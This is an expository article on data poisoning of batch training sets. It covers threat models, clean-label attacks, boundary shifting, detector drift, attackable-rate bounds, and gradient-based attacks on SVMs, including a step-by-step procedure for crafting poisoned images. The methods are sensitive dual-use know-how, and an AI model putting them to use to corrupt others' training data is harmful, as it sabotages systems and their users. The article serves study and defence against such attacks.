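# Data poisoning of batch training sets and the attacker's choice of samples

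## What it means to poison a batch training set

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training examples. The attacker adds examples to the training set, or alters existing ones, so that the trained model makes errors that suit the attacker. Other attacks don't interfere with training. In an evasion attack, for instance, someone disguises an input so that a finished model produces the wrong output. A poisoner acts before the model is finished and often never interacts with it afterward.

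### Training and the decision boundary

A learner, meaning the training algorithm together with the model it produces, starts from pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ): an input, such as an email, and the label that belongs to it, such as "spam". Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write training as a minimisation:

f* = argmin over f in F of Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here F is the set of functions the learner can choose from, such as all rules that split the data with a straight line. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the prediction f(xᵢ) is when the label is yᵢ. A common choice is the squared error, (f(x) − y)², which is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as the prediction gets further from the label. Training means finding the f in F with the smallest total loss.

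Each example contributes one term to that sum, regardless of its source. In the simplest case, f can only be a constant, and the constant that minimises squared error is the average of the labels. If 99 examples have the label 0, the learner settles on 0, and adding one example with the label 100 moves the answer to 1. Real learners are much more complicated, but an attacker still influences them by changing the terms in the sum.

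Minimising the sum is justified by the assumption, which statisticians call stationarity, that the model will be used on data from the same distribution as the training set. An attacker who can write to the training set deliberately breaks that assumption.

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a few labels. A spam filter, for example, can treat each email as a point whose coordinates are its word counts, and divide the space of possible emails into a region for spam and a region for everything else. The surface between the two regions is the decision boundary. Training determines where the boundary lies, and poisoning the training set moves it. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), illustrates this with a straight-line classifier for road signs. The attacker injects samples that rotate the line until stop signs fall on the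 speed-limit side.

### How outsiders reach the data

Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that people who build datasets often accept data from strangers, whereas ordinary computer security uses passwords and firewalls to keep strangers out. They accept it because models need more data than anyone can produce in-house or inspect by hand. Some attackers only have to leave corrupted data on the web and wait for a crawler to collect it. For example, anyone can post corrupted photographs on a social network from which a company scrapes faces for a recognition system. Other attackers can send samples directly to whoever assembles the data, for example by opening accounts and submitting ratings to a recommender system that learns from them, or by sending mail that a spam filter learns from.

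Security companies are exposed in the same way because they collect malicious programs for training from public repositories and from honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attacks. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov observed in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) that an attacker usually cannot access an existing training database but can often supply new material for it. An attacker is therefore more likely to be able to add samples than to edit those somebody else contributed, at least where the database is well guarded. Scraped images are an exception, since the person who posts a picture can alter it before the crawler collects it.

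### One change, then training

*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) defines the batch setting as one where the attacker poisons a whole training set and the victim then learns from it. When the learner updates on a stream of examples instead, the attacker acts many times, usually without knowing which examples will come next, but may observe the effect of each poisoned sample and adapt the next one.

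*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes the batch case as a game with a fixed order of moves. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, then the attacker, who may know that choice, chooses a procedure for contaminating the data. The learner trains on the contaminated set, and the resulting model is evaluated on test data. Because training happens only once, the attacker has no use for a procedure that adapts along the way. The attacker can take as long as necessary over the computation, but has to predict how the samples will affect training.

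Many deployed systems fall between the two settings. Huang and colleagues note that spam filters and intrusion detectors typically retrain at intervals on new data. Each retraining on a full collection is a batch problem on its own, but the attacker can act again before the next one.

### The threat model

A threat model needs to specify the attacker's goal, knowledge, control over the data and budget. Poisoning results mean little without one, since an attack that succeeds when the attacker knows the full training set may fail when the attacker lacks that knowledge.

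Researchers now usually sort attackers' goals into three types. An indiscriminate attack, also called an availability attack, raises the error on all inputs. A targeted attack changes the output on one or a few chosen test inputs, which the attacker leaves unaltered. A backdoor attack makes the model err only when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Only a backdoor attack therefore requires access to inputs at test time as well as to the training set.

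Huang and colleagues' work on SpamBayes, an email filter, shows the first two side by side. SpamBayes gives every word a spam score according to how often it turned up in spam and in legitimate mail during training. In what the researchers call a dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails stuffed with an entire dictionary. Once the filter has trained on them as spam, all those words look more like spam and ordinary mail begins to disappear from the inbox. That is indiscriminate. In their focused attack the emails contain only words that the attacker expects in one particular message, say a competitor's order, and the filter learns to block that message. That is targeted. (The word has another use: Zhang and colleagues call an attack targeted when it drives the model's parameters toward values the attacker has picked.)

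Knowledge runs from white-box, where the attacker knows the learner and its data, to black-box, where the attacker does not. Biggio and colleagues assumed white-box knowledge, which they called generally unrealistic, because it gives the worst case a defender could face. They also pointed out the usual workaround, which is to draw a substitute training set from the same source. The attacker trains a surrogate model on this set, computes the attack against the surrogate and hopes it also works on the target model. Cinà and colleagues classify this as a black-box attack, although it requires some knowledge of the data or the model, and others call it gray-box. They also consider whether the attacker has the exact test inputs, which papers often leave unstated. An attack built around one photograph of a person may not work on another photograph of the same person. In one set of 200 focused attacks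 in the SpamBayes experiments, the attacker had only partial knowledge of the test input by design, guessing each word of the target email with a probability of one half.

The attacker may add samples, alter existing ones, or both, and may or may not control the labels. An attack that changes only labels is a label-flip attack. If the attacker changes inputs but must accept whatever labels those inputs are given, the rest of the literature calls the attack clean-label. Controlling the training code or the model's parameters goes beyond data poisoning. So does running the whole training job as a dishonest contractor, which many papers on backdoors assume the attacker can do.

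The attacker's budget can be given as the number of poisoned samples, m, or as the poisoning rate, which is their share of the training set. If the attacker adds m samples to n clean ones, the rate is m/(n + m); if the attacker alters m of n existing samples, it is m/n. Huang and colleagues plotted the damage to SpamBayes against the rate, from zero to ten percent, starting from 10,000 messages. Adding about 101 attack emails to those messages gives a rate of one percent, and adding about 1,111 gives ten percent. A spammer can send that many in moments.

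A reader needs both the poisoning rate and the number of poisoned samples to judge the attacker's workload and how much of the data is clean. Cinà and colleagues class an attack as small if it poisons up to ten percent of the training set, medium up to thirty percent, and high above that. In a dataset of 100 million images, a small attack could therefore involve ten million poisoned images, while a hundred poisoned images would be a rate of 0.0001 percent. Where the attacker alters samples, there is usually also a limit on how much each one can differ from the original, such as a maximum change per pixel.

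### Two senses of a correct label

A poisoned sample is label-preserving, or clean-label, if its label is the one a correct labeller would give it. That phrase covers two things.

In the strict sense, the label is correct under the real rule that separates the classes. For example, the emails in the dictionary attack look odd, but they are unsolicited junk, so they are spam by definition. They damage the filter even though they are all correctly labeled.

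In the loose sense, a label is correct if it looks right to a person. The standard example is an image altered too slightly for anyone to notice. If an attacker adds a faint pattern to a picture of a dog, it still looks like a dog and keeps the label "dog", but the network's internal representation of it may now be close to that of a quite different picture. Goldblum and colleagues write that such images "appear to be labeled correctly". For photographs, there is often no rule for the correct label beyond what people see, so only the loose sense can be checked. Where a definite rule exists, the strict sense is more informative because it limits the attacker to samples that agree with the rule.

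Neither sense is quite the same as the attacker lacking control over labels, though papers often conflate them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines clean-label poisoning by who assigns the label. In its malware example, attackers submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, and anti-virus signatures or some other outside process label them. If the signatures mislabel a file, its label is false even though the attacker did not control it.

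Label-preserving attacks matter in practice because they don't require access to the labelling process, which most outsiders lack. They also evade the obvious safeguard of having a person check every label, because the labels are correct.

### From "causative attack" to "poisoning"

Barreno and colleagues called an attack causative if it influences the training data, and exploratory if it only probes the learner. They also classified attacks as targeted or indiscriminate, and as violating either integrity, by letting intrusions through, or availability, by causing so many errors that the system becomes useless. These distinctions are independent, so an attack can be a targeted availability attack, which makes the system unusable for one person or one service. Huang and colleagues placed their focused attack on SpamBayes in this category.

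Biggio and colleagues then used "poisoning" for one kind of causative attack, the injection of specially crafted points into the training data. The term now also covers altering existing samples, and the axes have partly merged. In the current NIST taxonomy (March 2025), availability poisoning is indiscriminate, while targeted and backdoor poisoning are both integrity violations. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use the same three goals in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, but say "untargeted" instead of "indiscriminate".

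Zhao and colleagues credit Barreno and colleagues with introducing poisoning attacks in 2006. Vassilev and colleagues instead identify the first as an attack from the same year on software that generates signatures for recognising network worms, followed in 2008 by one on spam filters. Barreno and colleagues mainly contributed a taxonomy and a mathematical model of an attack on a simple learner, so who was first depends on whether one counts the idea or a working attack on an existing system.

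The real incidents Vassilev and colleagues list fit the batch definition poorly, because in each one the attackers targeted a system that kept updating after release. Users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages within a day of its release in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and somebody submitted variants of a ransomware family to the malware service VirusTotal to make it misclassify them. The case for taking batch poisoning seriously therefore rests mostly on experiments in which researchers play the attacker and choose the threat model themselves.

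## How correctly labelled samples move a decision boundary

A learner's decision boundary depends on the positions of the training samples as well as their labels. An attacker who chooses those positions can therefore move the boundary even if every label is correct.

### Two classifiers on a line

Suppose a spam filter gives each email a single score for how suspicious its words are. The training set has 100 legitimate emails (class A) with an average score of 0 and 100 spam emails (class B) with an average of 4. A nearest-centroid classifier computes the two averages and assigns each new email to the class with the closer average, so its threshold is 2.

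A spammer now sends ten emails with enough suspicious words to score 15 each, and whoever labels them will correctly mark them as spam. The average of class B becomes (100 × 4 + 10 × 15)/110 = 5, and the threshold moves to 2.5. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, the share of ordinary spam that reaches the inbox rises from 2.3 to 6.7 percent, at a poisoning rate of 4.8 percent. The share of legitimate mail misclassified as spam falls from 2.3 to 0.6 percent.

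Adding m samples at position x to n samples with mean μ moves their mean by m(x − μ)/(n + m), and the threshold by half that. A few distant samples can therefore move the threshold as far as many closer ones. For example, one email with a score of 105 has the same effect as ten with a score of 15. A filter that rejects scores above 8 removes most of this advantage. Ten samples at 8 raise the threshold only to 2.18 and the error on spam to 3.5 percent, and the spammer would need 34 of them to raise the threshold to 2.5.

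Now suppose every email scoring below 2 is legitimate and every email scoring above 2 is spam. The averages are still 0 and 4, but the samples are more tightly clustered, so the highest legitimate score in the training set is 1.0 and the lowest spam score is 3.0. A maximum-margin classifier puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest sample on either side, which is again at 2.0. The ten emails at 15 have no effect because they aren't the nearest spam. But one legitimate email with a score of 1.8 moves the boundary to 2.4, halfway between 1.8 and 3.0, and spam scoring between 2.0 and 2.4 now gets through. The same email would move the nearest-centroid threshold by less than 0.01, so an attacker has to know which learner is in use to know which sample to send.

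### Support vectors

In more than one dimension, the maximum-margin classifier is the support vector machine (SVM), which Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked in 2012. It classifies an input x by the sign of w·x + b, where the vector w determines which way the boundary faces and the number b determines its position. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, write its training as

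minimise ½ w·w + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The labels yᵢ are +1 or −1. A shorter w means a wider margin, and ξᵢ measures how far sample i intrudes into the margin or past the boundary. The constant C sets the price of intrusion. The solution always has the form

w = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C

so the direction of the boundary is a weighted sum of the training samples, and αᵢ is the weight of sample i. A sample that lies on its correct side, beyond the margin, has a weight of zero, and deleting it would change nothing. A sample exactly on the margin usually has a weight between 0 and C and is a support vector. One that intrudes into the margin or lies on the wrong side has the full weight C. (Many authors call these support vectors too.)

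In the email example, the samples at 1.0 and 3.0 each have a weight of 0.5, and the ten at 15 have a weight of zero. When the email at 1.8 is added, it and the spam at 3.0 each take a weight of about 1.39, and the weight of the email at 1.0 drops to zero. If C is smaller than 1.39, the new sample can't take that much weight. It then falls inside the margin, and the boundary's position also depends on other samples. C therefore limits the influence of a single sample, since its contribution to w can be no longer than C times the length of xᵢ.

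### Dragging an average toward a target

In the nearest-centroid example, the filter always rejected scores above 8. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a learner whose filter moves with its average. Centroid anomaly detection, which several network intrusion detectors use, trains only on ordinary traffic. It computes the average c of the training samples and raises an alarm at any input farther than a radius r from c. It updates c after each input it accepts, while r stays fixed. This is online learning, so it falls outside the batch definition, but the geometry is much the same.

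The attacker knows the detector's current state and wants it to accept an exploit that lies outside the sphere. Since the detector discards whatever falls outside, the best sample lies on the edge of the sphere, on the line from the centre to the exploit. The detector accepts it, the centre shifts slightly toward the exploit, and the attacker repeats the step from the new edge. The samples are harmless. For web traffic, Kloft and Laskov build them by joining pieces of ordinary requests and placing the result where the server ignores it, so "normal" is arguably the right label for each.

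They measure progress by the displacement D, the distance the centre has moved toward the exploit, in radii. If the detector started with n samples and never forgets any, the attacker's i-th sample moves the centre by 1/(n + i) radii. Adding up these steps gives

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n), or equivalently i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

The number of samples the attacker needs therefore grows exponentially with the distance. With n = 1,000, a displacement of three radii takes at least 19,086 samples. But a detector that keeps every old sample can't follow genuine changes in traffic, so practical ones keep a fixed number. If each new sample replaces an average one, every step is 1/n of a radius, D equals i/n, and three radii take only 3,000 samples. Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the old sample nearest to the new one, which should preserve variety. The attacker's progress was still linear, and it was faster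 in higher dimensions. Against such a detector trained on 250 real web requests, the attacker had to overwrite between 2 and 35 percent of the training set, depending on the exploit.

All of this assumes that the attacker supplies all the new data. If the attacker supplies only a share ν, each step pushes the centre forward by ν/n on average, while ordinary traffic pulls it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The two balance at

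D = ν/(1 − ν)

and the expected displacement never exceeds this, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5 percent of the traffic can expect to move the centre by at most 0.053 radii, and one with 20 percent by 0.25. For the 20 exploits in the study, the displacement required was between 0.058 and 0.179 radii, which corresponds to shares between 5.5 and 15.2 percent. A simulation of the hardest case agreed closely with the formula: the attack succeeded with 16 percent of the traffic and failed with 14. On a busy website, that much traffic would be expensive to generate.

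The formula depends on the assumption that the detector keeps accepting all ordinary traffic as its centre moves. When Kloft and Laskov dropped that assumption, the bound became somewhat looser, but it hardly changed as long as false alarms stayed rare.

A batch version would be slightly harder to attack. If a fixed sphere screened the whole collection before a single round of training, the attacker couldn't move its edge first, so poisoned samples placed there would shift the average by ν radii. The difference is negligible when 5 percent of the samples are poisoned, but at 50 percent the average would move half a radius instead of a whole one.

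### Why the overall error can stay low

The boundary of a nearest-centroid classifier is easy to move because the classifier doesn't have to classify its own training samples correctly. Much of the theory concerns empirical risk minimisers (ERMs), which classify all their training samples correctly whenever some rule available to them does. The maximum-margin classifier is an ERM when a boundary can separate the classes perfectly.

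Correctly labelled samples can raise an ERM learner's overall error only slightly if the real rule is among those it can choose. The real rule makes no mistakes on the poisoned training set, so the rule the learner picks makes none either, including on the clean samples. In the email example, the boundary has to stay between 1.0 and 3.0 whatever correctly labelled emails the attacker adds. None of the two hundred clean emails fell in that gap, so few future emails are likely to.

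*Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) proves a general bound. With n clean samples, every empirical risk minimizer (ERM) has an expected error of at most on the order of d log(n/d)/n, however many correctly labelled samples the attacker adds after seeing the clean ones. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the available rules can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers in k dimensions, d is k + 1.

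Some learners that do better than this on clean data do worse under attack. The one-inclusion graph algorithm, whose guarantee rests on leaving out one sample at a time, has an error of order d/n on clean data, which is essentially the best possible. Larsen and colleagues construct a case with d = 1 in which adding n correctly labelled samples raises its expected error to 1/4. Learners that take a majority vote over large subsets of the data lose only the logarithmic factor, but a constant number of added samples is enough to cause that loss. The proofs for clean data assume that the samples are interchangeable, and an attacker who looks at the clean samples before choosing new ones breaks that assumption. If the attacker must choose without seeing the clean samples, the one-inclusion graph algorithm again has an error of order d/n. It is not known whether any learner can achieve this against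 an attacker who sees them first.

### The attackable rate

A low overall error doesn't protect any particular input. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, therefore study targeted attacks in the strict sense of a correct label. Their attacker knows the real rule h*, the clean training set S and the test input x, and may add any set of samples P(x) that h* labels correctly. The input is attackable if some such set makes the learner L misclassify it. The attackable rate is the probability that a random test input is attackable:

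atk = max over P of Pr[ L(S ∪ P(x)) misclassifies x ], with x drawn from the clean distribution

The attacker can prepare a different set of poisoning samples P(x) for each test point x. A learner can therefore have an attackable rate of 1 even if the model it produces after any single attack classifies almost every point correctly.

Blum and colleagues give an example with intervals. The learner must find the interval between 0 and 1 in which inputs are positive, but the true interval is empty, so every correctly labelled sample is negative. One ERM returns the shortest interval that fits the data, which is the empty one, and no correctly labelled sample can change that. Another returns the longest interval that fits, so it labels the widest gap between samples positive. To attack an input x, the attacker adds negative samples to all the other gaps until the one containing x is the widest.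 If no single input has nonzero probability, this works for practically every x, and the attackable rate is 1. The gap containing x may still be tiny, in which case the model misclassifies almost no other inputs.

The cautious learner is safe because truthful samples can only extend its interval over points that really are positive. The same argument covers every class of rules in which the intersection of two rules is also in the class. Thresholds on a line are safe with any ERM, because an attack can succeed only in the gap between the two classes. The email at 1.8 therefore does about as much damage as an attack can do in one dimension.

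### Linear classifiers in more dimensions

In two or more dimensions, the attacker can also tilt the boundary, and the results are much worse for the learner. Blum and colleagues prove that if inputs may lie arbitrarily close to the real boundary, no learner can guarantee a small attackable rate for linear classifiers, however much clean data it has.

The proof uses a sphere that a plane cuts in a circle. All clean inputs lie on the circle and are positive, while everything on one side of the circle is negative. To attack a point x on the circle, the attacker draws a second circle of the same size on the negative side, touching the first only at x, and adds as many samples from it as there are clean ones, all correctly labelled negative. The training set now contains two circles with opposite labels, and because the learner cannot tell which is the real one, it will get x wrong half the time.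 The construction is artificial, since every clean input sits exactly on the boundary, but it rules out a general guarantee.

A margin between the clean inputs and the boundary makes a guarantee possible, but the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, k. Suppose all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 and no clean input is closer than γ/2 to the boundary. A learner can cover the ball with small balls of radius γ/2 and label each input according to a training sample in the same small ball. No correctly labelled sample from the clean region can make it mislabel a clean input, but it needs on the order of (2/γ)^k/ε clean samples, times some further factors, to bring the attackable rate down to ε. With γ = 1/8 and ten dimensions, (2/γ)^k is about a trillion. Other learners can't avoid exponential growth altogether. For this margin and more than 256 dimensions,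 Blum and colleagues show that every learner needs at least about e^((k−1)/128)/(192ε) samples in the worst case. In two dimensions, a learner can use far fewer samples by searching for the boundary's direction through repeated halving, and the number it needs grows only slightly faster than log(1/γ).

A single poisoned sample can make the SVM mislabel a test input. In the worst case with γ = 1/8, the SVM's expected attackable rate stays above ε unless it has at least e^(k/128)/(768ε) clean samples. In this case, most of the clean inputs sit at a single negative point, and the rest are positive and spread over half a sphere. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly all far apart, so a positive test input has no close neighbour in the training set. The attacker adds one correctly labelled negative sample just across the true boundary, closer to the test input than any positive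 sample is, and the SVM labels the input negative.

The practical importance of this result depends on the constants. For ε = 1 percent and 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit, the bound is only about 60 samples. At 2,560 dimensions it is 63 million. The bound also applies to one unfavourable distribution, and real data may be more favourable. Still, the SVM has the best possible error rate for linear classifiers on clean data, so low error on clean data evidently doesn't guarantee robustness. The reverse partly holds, since Blum and colleagues prove that any deterministic learner whose attackable rate approaches zero as data accumulate also has an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

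### A limit on the number of poisoned samples

In most of these results, the attacker can add any number of samples. If the attacker can add at most t, every class of rules with a finite VC dimension becomes learnable with a small attackable rate. Blum and colleagues split the training set at random into 10t + 1 blocks, train a separate model on each and take a majority vote. The poisoned samples can fall in at most t blocks. The vote gets an input wrong only if at least 5t + 1 models misclassify it, and at least 4t + 1 of those were trained only on clean data. Such errors are rare if each block is large enough.

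This takes on the order of dt/ε clean samples, up to a logarithmic factor, and for some classes of rules every learner needs at least that order. The attackable rate is therefore roughly proportional to t/n, so doubling the clean data lets the defender tolerate about twice as many poisoned samples at the same attackable rate.

Blum and colleagues left open whether a learner could protect itself by abstaining when something looks wrong. Later work has studied this question for streams of data in which an attacker inserts correctly labelled samples among the clean ones. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) credits Goel and colleagues with a learner for the case where the clean distribution is known. Over T rounds, it makes on the order of d² log T mistakes and abstains on the order of d times on clean inputs. The best possible trade-off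 between mistakes and abstentions was still unknown.

### What the attacker gives up by keeping labels true

Label flipping lets the attacker contradict the clean data. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) consider an attacker who knows the whole training set and can flip up to L labels to maximize an SVM's error. Finding the best set of flips is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method is known, so they use heuristics. One is to favour flipping samples that the SVM classifies correctly and with confidence, which are those with α = 0. Once flipped, such a sample is likely to end up on the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. It then gains weight, and the boundary turns toward it. An attacker who labels samples correctly can't do this. The ten spam emails at 15 have no influence on a maximum-margin classifier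 because their labels are right.

The difference between mislabelled and correctly labelled samples is greatest in indiscriminate attacks. Xiao and colleagues cite a worst-case lower bound of 2η on the test error when an adversary flips a share η of the labels, so flipping 10 percent can force an error of 20 percent, and more data at the same flip rate won't help. The error that correctly labelled samples can cause in an empirical risk minimizer shrinks toward zero as clean data accumulate, even if poisoned samples far outnumber clean ones.

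True labels protect a nearest-centroid classifier much less. If the spammer could have the ten emails at 15 labelled as legitimate, the threshold would move to 2.68, compared with 2.5 for true labels. With the filter at 8, the thresholds are 2.36 and 2.18. False labels double the movement in that case, but the attack still works with true labels.

In a targeted attack with a fixed number of samples, the attacker may do as well with correct labels as with false ones. Blum and colleagues point out that their voting method works just as well against t falsely labelled samples, so in the worst case over classes of a given VC dimension, correct labels don't make the defender's task fundamentally easier. They can still help the defender with particular learners or classes.

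Being able to replace clean samples can help an attacker more than being able to mislabel samples. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) derives a lower bound from test inputs that occur so rarely in the training set that the attacker can alter every copy, which leaves the learner to guess. An attacker who can only add samples can't remove evidence in this way. Blum and colleagues describe earlier results in which an attacker replaces roughly √n of n training samples with other correctly labelled ones. This raises the learner's chance of failing on a chosen input to almost 1, provided that chance was already non-negligible.

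The guarantees for true labels also require that the input determines the label. Blum and colleagues consider only this case because it is unclear how to define "clean-label" otherwise. Email often fails this condition, because an unsolicited message is spam whatever words it contains. Suppose the spammer sends ten unsolicited emails written so innocently that each scores −7. The average of class B falls to 3, the threshold drops to 1.5, and the filter now blocks 6.7 percent of legitimate mail instead of 2.3 percent. All ten labels are true, but the training set is the same as if someone had added ten legitimate emails and mislabelled them as spam.

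## Computing the most damaging samples

When each sample is a single number, an attacker can find a damaging one by inspection, such as the legitimate email that scores 1.8. A picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, too many for anyone to see which combination of values would do the most harm in a training set, so the attacker has to compute it.

### An optimisation inside an optimisation

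Let D be the clean training set, P the attacker's poisoned samples and θ the parameters that training adjusts, such as the slope of a line or the weights of a neural network. The attacker's problem is

maximise A(θ*) over P in Φ, where θ* = argmin over θ of L(D ∪ P, θ)

L is the loss that the learner minimises, including any penalty on large parameters. A measures how well the trained model serves the attacker's goal. Φ contains every set of poisoned samples that the attacker could deliver, given the budget, the permitted pixel values and any restriction on labels. An attacker who expects a filter can also restrict Φ to samples that would pass it. The problem is bilevel because the attacker can't evaluate A without first solving the learner's problem.

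In an indiscriminate attack, A is usually the loss on a validation set of clean samples that the attacker keeps out of training to estimate the damage. In a targeted attack, A can be the loss on the chosen test input. Cinà and colleagues point out that the same formula covers attacks with true labels and with false ones, since they differ only in which labels the attacker may use.

Each evaluation of A takes a full training run. To test how each pixel of one image affects the result, the attacker would have to train 784 more models, just to find the direction of one small step. Mei and Zhu (2015) note in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* that bilevel problems are NP-hard in general. Such problems can be difficult even when training is easy. The training loss of an SVM is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, so going downhill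 always leads to the lowest point. But the attacker's objective, as a function of the poisoned sample's position, can still have several separate peaks.

Most attacks therefore use an approximate method. The attacker fixes the poisoned sample's label in advance, works on one sample at a time and uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the sample a short way in the direction that raises A fastest. This leads to a local maximum of A, which may not be the highest value possible.

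### Differentiating through training

To use gradient ascent, the attacker has to calculate how A changes as the sample moves. The sample affects A only through training, so the attacker also has to calculate how the trained parameters change with the sample. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard derivation for one poisoned sample x with a fixed label.

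When training has reached a minimum, the gradient of the training loss with respect to the parameters is zero:

∇θ L(x, θ*) = 0

Now the attacker moves x by a small amount dx. The old parameters no longer satisfy this equation, so retraining shifts them by some dθ that makes the gradient zero again. To first order,

H dθ + M dx = 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. M measures how much moving the sample changes the gradient. If H has an inverse, the parameters respond at the rate

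dθ/dx = −H⁻¹M

and the chain rule gives the effect on the attacker's objective:

dA/dx = −(∇θA)ᵀ H⁻¹ M

Moving a sample has a large effect if it greatly changes the sample's loss gradient with respect to the parameters (M), if the rest of the data only weakly constrain the parameters in that direction (H⁻¹), and if the resulting parameter change helps the attacker (∇θA). The attacker can compute the whole gradient of their objective with respect to the sample from one trained model.

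If the learner's problem has constraints, as the SVM's does, a zero gradient is not enough to identify the solution, so the attacker uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions instead. These equations and inequalities describe the minimum of a constrained problem, and the attacker differentiates the equations in the same way. Other researchers have extended the derivation to matrix factorisation, a model behind many recommender systems.

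### A regression with one parameter

Ridge regression fits a line to data while penalising steep slopes. If the line has to pass through the origin, it is y = θx, and training minimises ½Σ(yᵢ − θxᵢ)² + ½λθ². The solution is

θ* = Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + λ)

Suppose the clean data give 10 for both the numerator and the denominator, so the slope is 1. Adding a sample (x, y) changes it to

θ* = (10 + xy) / (10 + x²)

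The sample (1, 0) lowers the slope to 0.909, and (2, 0) lowers it to 0.714. Doubling the distance roughly triples the damage.

The implicit gradient predicts this without retraining. At (1, 0), H is 10 + x² = 11 and M is 2θx − y = 1.818, so dθ/dx = −0.165. Moving the sample from x = 1 to x = 1.1 should lower the slope by 0.0165, and retraining lowers it by 0.0170. If the attacker wants the slope as low as possible and keeps the label at 0, the gradient always points away from zero, so the sample moves outward without bound unless Φ limits it.

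The starting point can matter a great deal. Suppose the attacker fixes the label at −1 and wants to push the slope as far from 1 as possible, in either direction. Gradient ascent from any positive x leads to x = 20.5, where the slope is −0.02. Gradient ascent from x = −0.9 stops at x = −0.49, where the slope is 1.02, because a small step either way would bring the slope closer to 1. The attacker can therefore get stuck at a nearly useless sample even when the learner's problem is very simple.

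If the real rule is y = x, every correctly labelled sample has y = x, and the new slope is (10 + x²)/(10 + x²) = 1 for any x. An attacker who has to label samples correctly therefore can't change the slope. If the clean data had produced a slope slightly different from the real one, such samples would move it closer to the real one. But this only holds because a straight line can express the real rule. Suppose the rule is y = x for x ≤ 2, the range containing all the clean samples, and y = 2 beyond that. The sample (10, 2) is then correctly labelled, and it lowers the slope to 0.27.

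### Attacking a support vector machine

The attack that Biggio and colleagues published in 2012 applies this method to SVMs. It runs as follows:

1. The attacker draws a validation set, copies a sample from one class and gives the copy the label of the other class. In the task of telling 7s from 1s, for example, the starting sample is a picture of a 7 with the label "1".
2. The attacker trains an SVM on the training set plus this sample.
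3. The attacker computes the gradient of the validation loss with respect to each of the sample's 784 pixel values. The loss here is the hinge loss, the amount by which validation samples intrude into the margin or cross the boundary.
4. The attacker moves the sample a small fixed distance along the gradient and leaves its label alone.
5. The attacker updates the SVM for the new position and returns to step 3, until the validation loss stops rising noticeably.

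Step 3 relies on the KKT conditions, which relate each sample's weight α to its position relative to the margin. When the poisoned sample moves slightly, the weights of the samples exactly on the margin and the offset b must change to keep those samples there. These changes are the solution to a system of linear equations, one for each sample on the margin plus one more. The solution stops being valid as soon as a sample moves onto or off the margin, so the attacker takes many tiny steps. Each retraining starts from the SVM already trained on the clean data, so it takes little computation.

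The poisoned sample's own weight multiplies every term of the gradient. If the weight is zero, the gradient is also zero and gives the attacker no direction in which to move the sample. Flipping the label helps by giving the sample a nonzero weight at the start. A badly placed starting sample can still lose its weight as the attacker moves it, which ends the attack early.

The method also works on SVMs with curved boundaries. Biggio and colleagues first tried it on two overlapping clouds of points in a plane, with 25 training samples each. Against a straight boundary, the method moved the poisoned sample to the corner of the permitted area, much as the sample in the regression example keeps moving outward. When the boundary was curved, it moved the sample to the position in that area with the highest classification error.

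They then used handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images, in three tasks that involved distinguishing 7 from 1, 9 from 8 and 4 from 0. Each training set had 100 images and each validation set 500. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image, a poisoning rate of 1 percent, raised the test error from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent. The false label caused some of the damage, but optimising the image raised the error much further. As they added more poisoned images one at a time, the average error kept rising, though individual runs varied a lot.

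One image in 100 is a favourable case for the attacker. With C fixed, the maximum weight of a single sample does not depend on the size of the training set, so one image among 10,000 would probably matter far less.

The attack isn't label-preserving, because the sample starts with a false label and nothing in the method makes that label true. The optimisation does make the image look more like its label. The foot of the 7 straightens until it looks more like a 1, and the 4 gains a rounded outline like a 0. Biggio and colleagues didn't test whether a person would accept the result as a 1 or a 0, and they named the need to control labels as an important practical limitation. A spam filter, for instance, takes its labels from its users, so an attacker can send any message but can't guarantee how users will label it.

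### Aiming at a chosen model

An attacker can also decide first what the trained model should look like, and then search for data that produce it. Mei and Zhu took this idea from machine teaching, in which a teacher who knows how a student learns designs the best set of examples for a lesson. Their attacker edits the clean inputs X into X′ and minimises

½‖θ*(X′) − θ†‖² + (μ/2)‖X′ − X‖²

The first term is the distance between the trained parameters and the target θ†. The second is the attacker's effort, which grows with the size of the changes and is weighted by μ. Mei and Zhu assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training set, that the training problem is convex, and that the attacker can change inputs continuously. Each step requires retraining the model once and, for most learners, solving a linear system.

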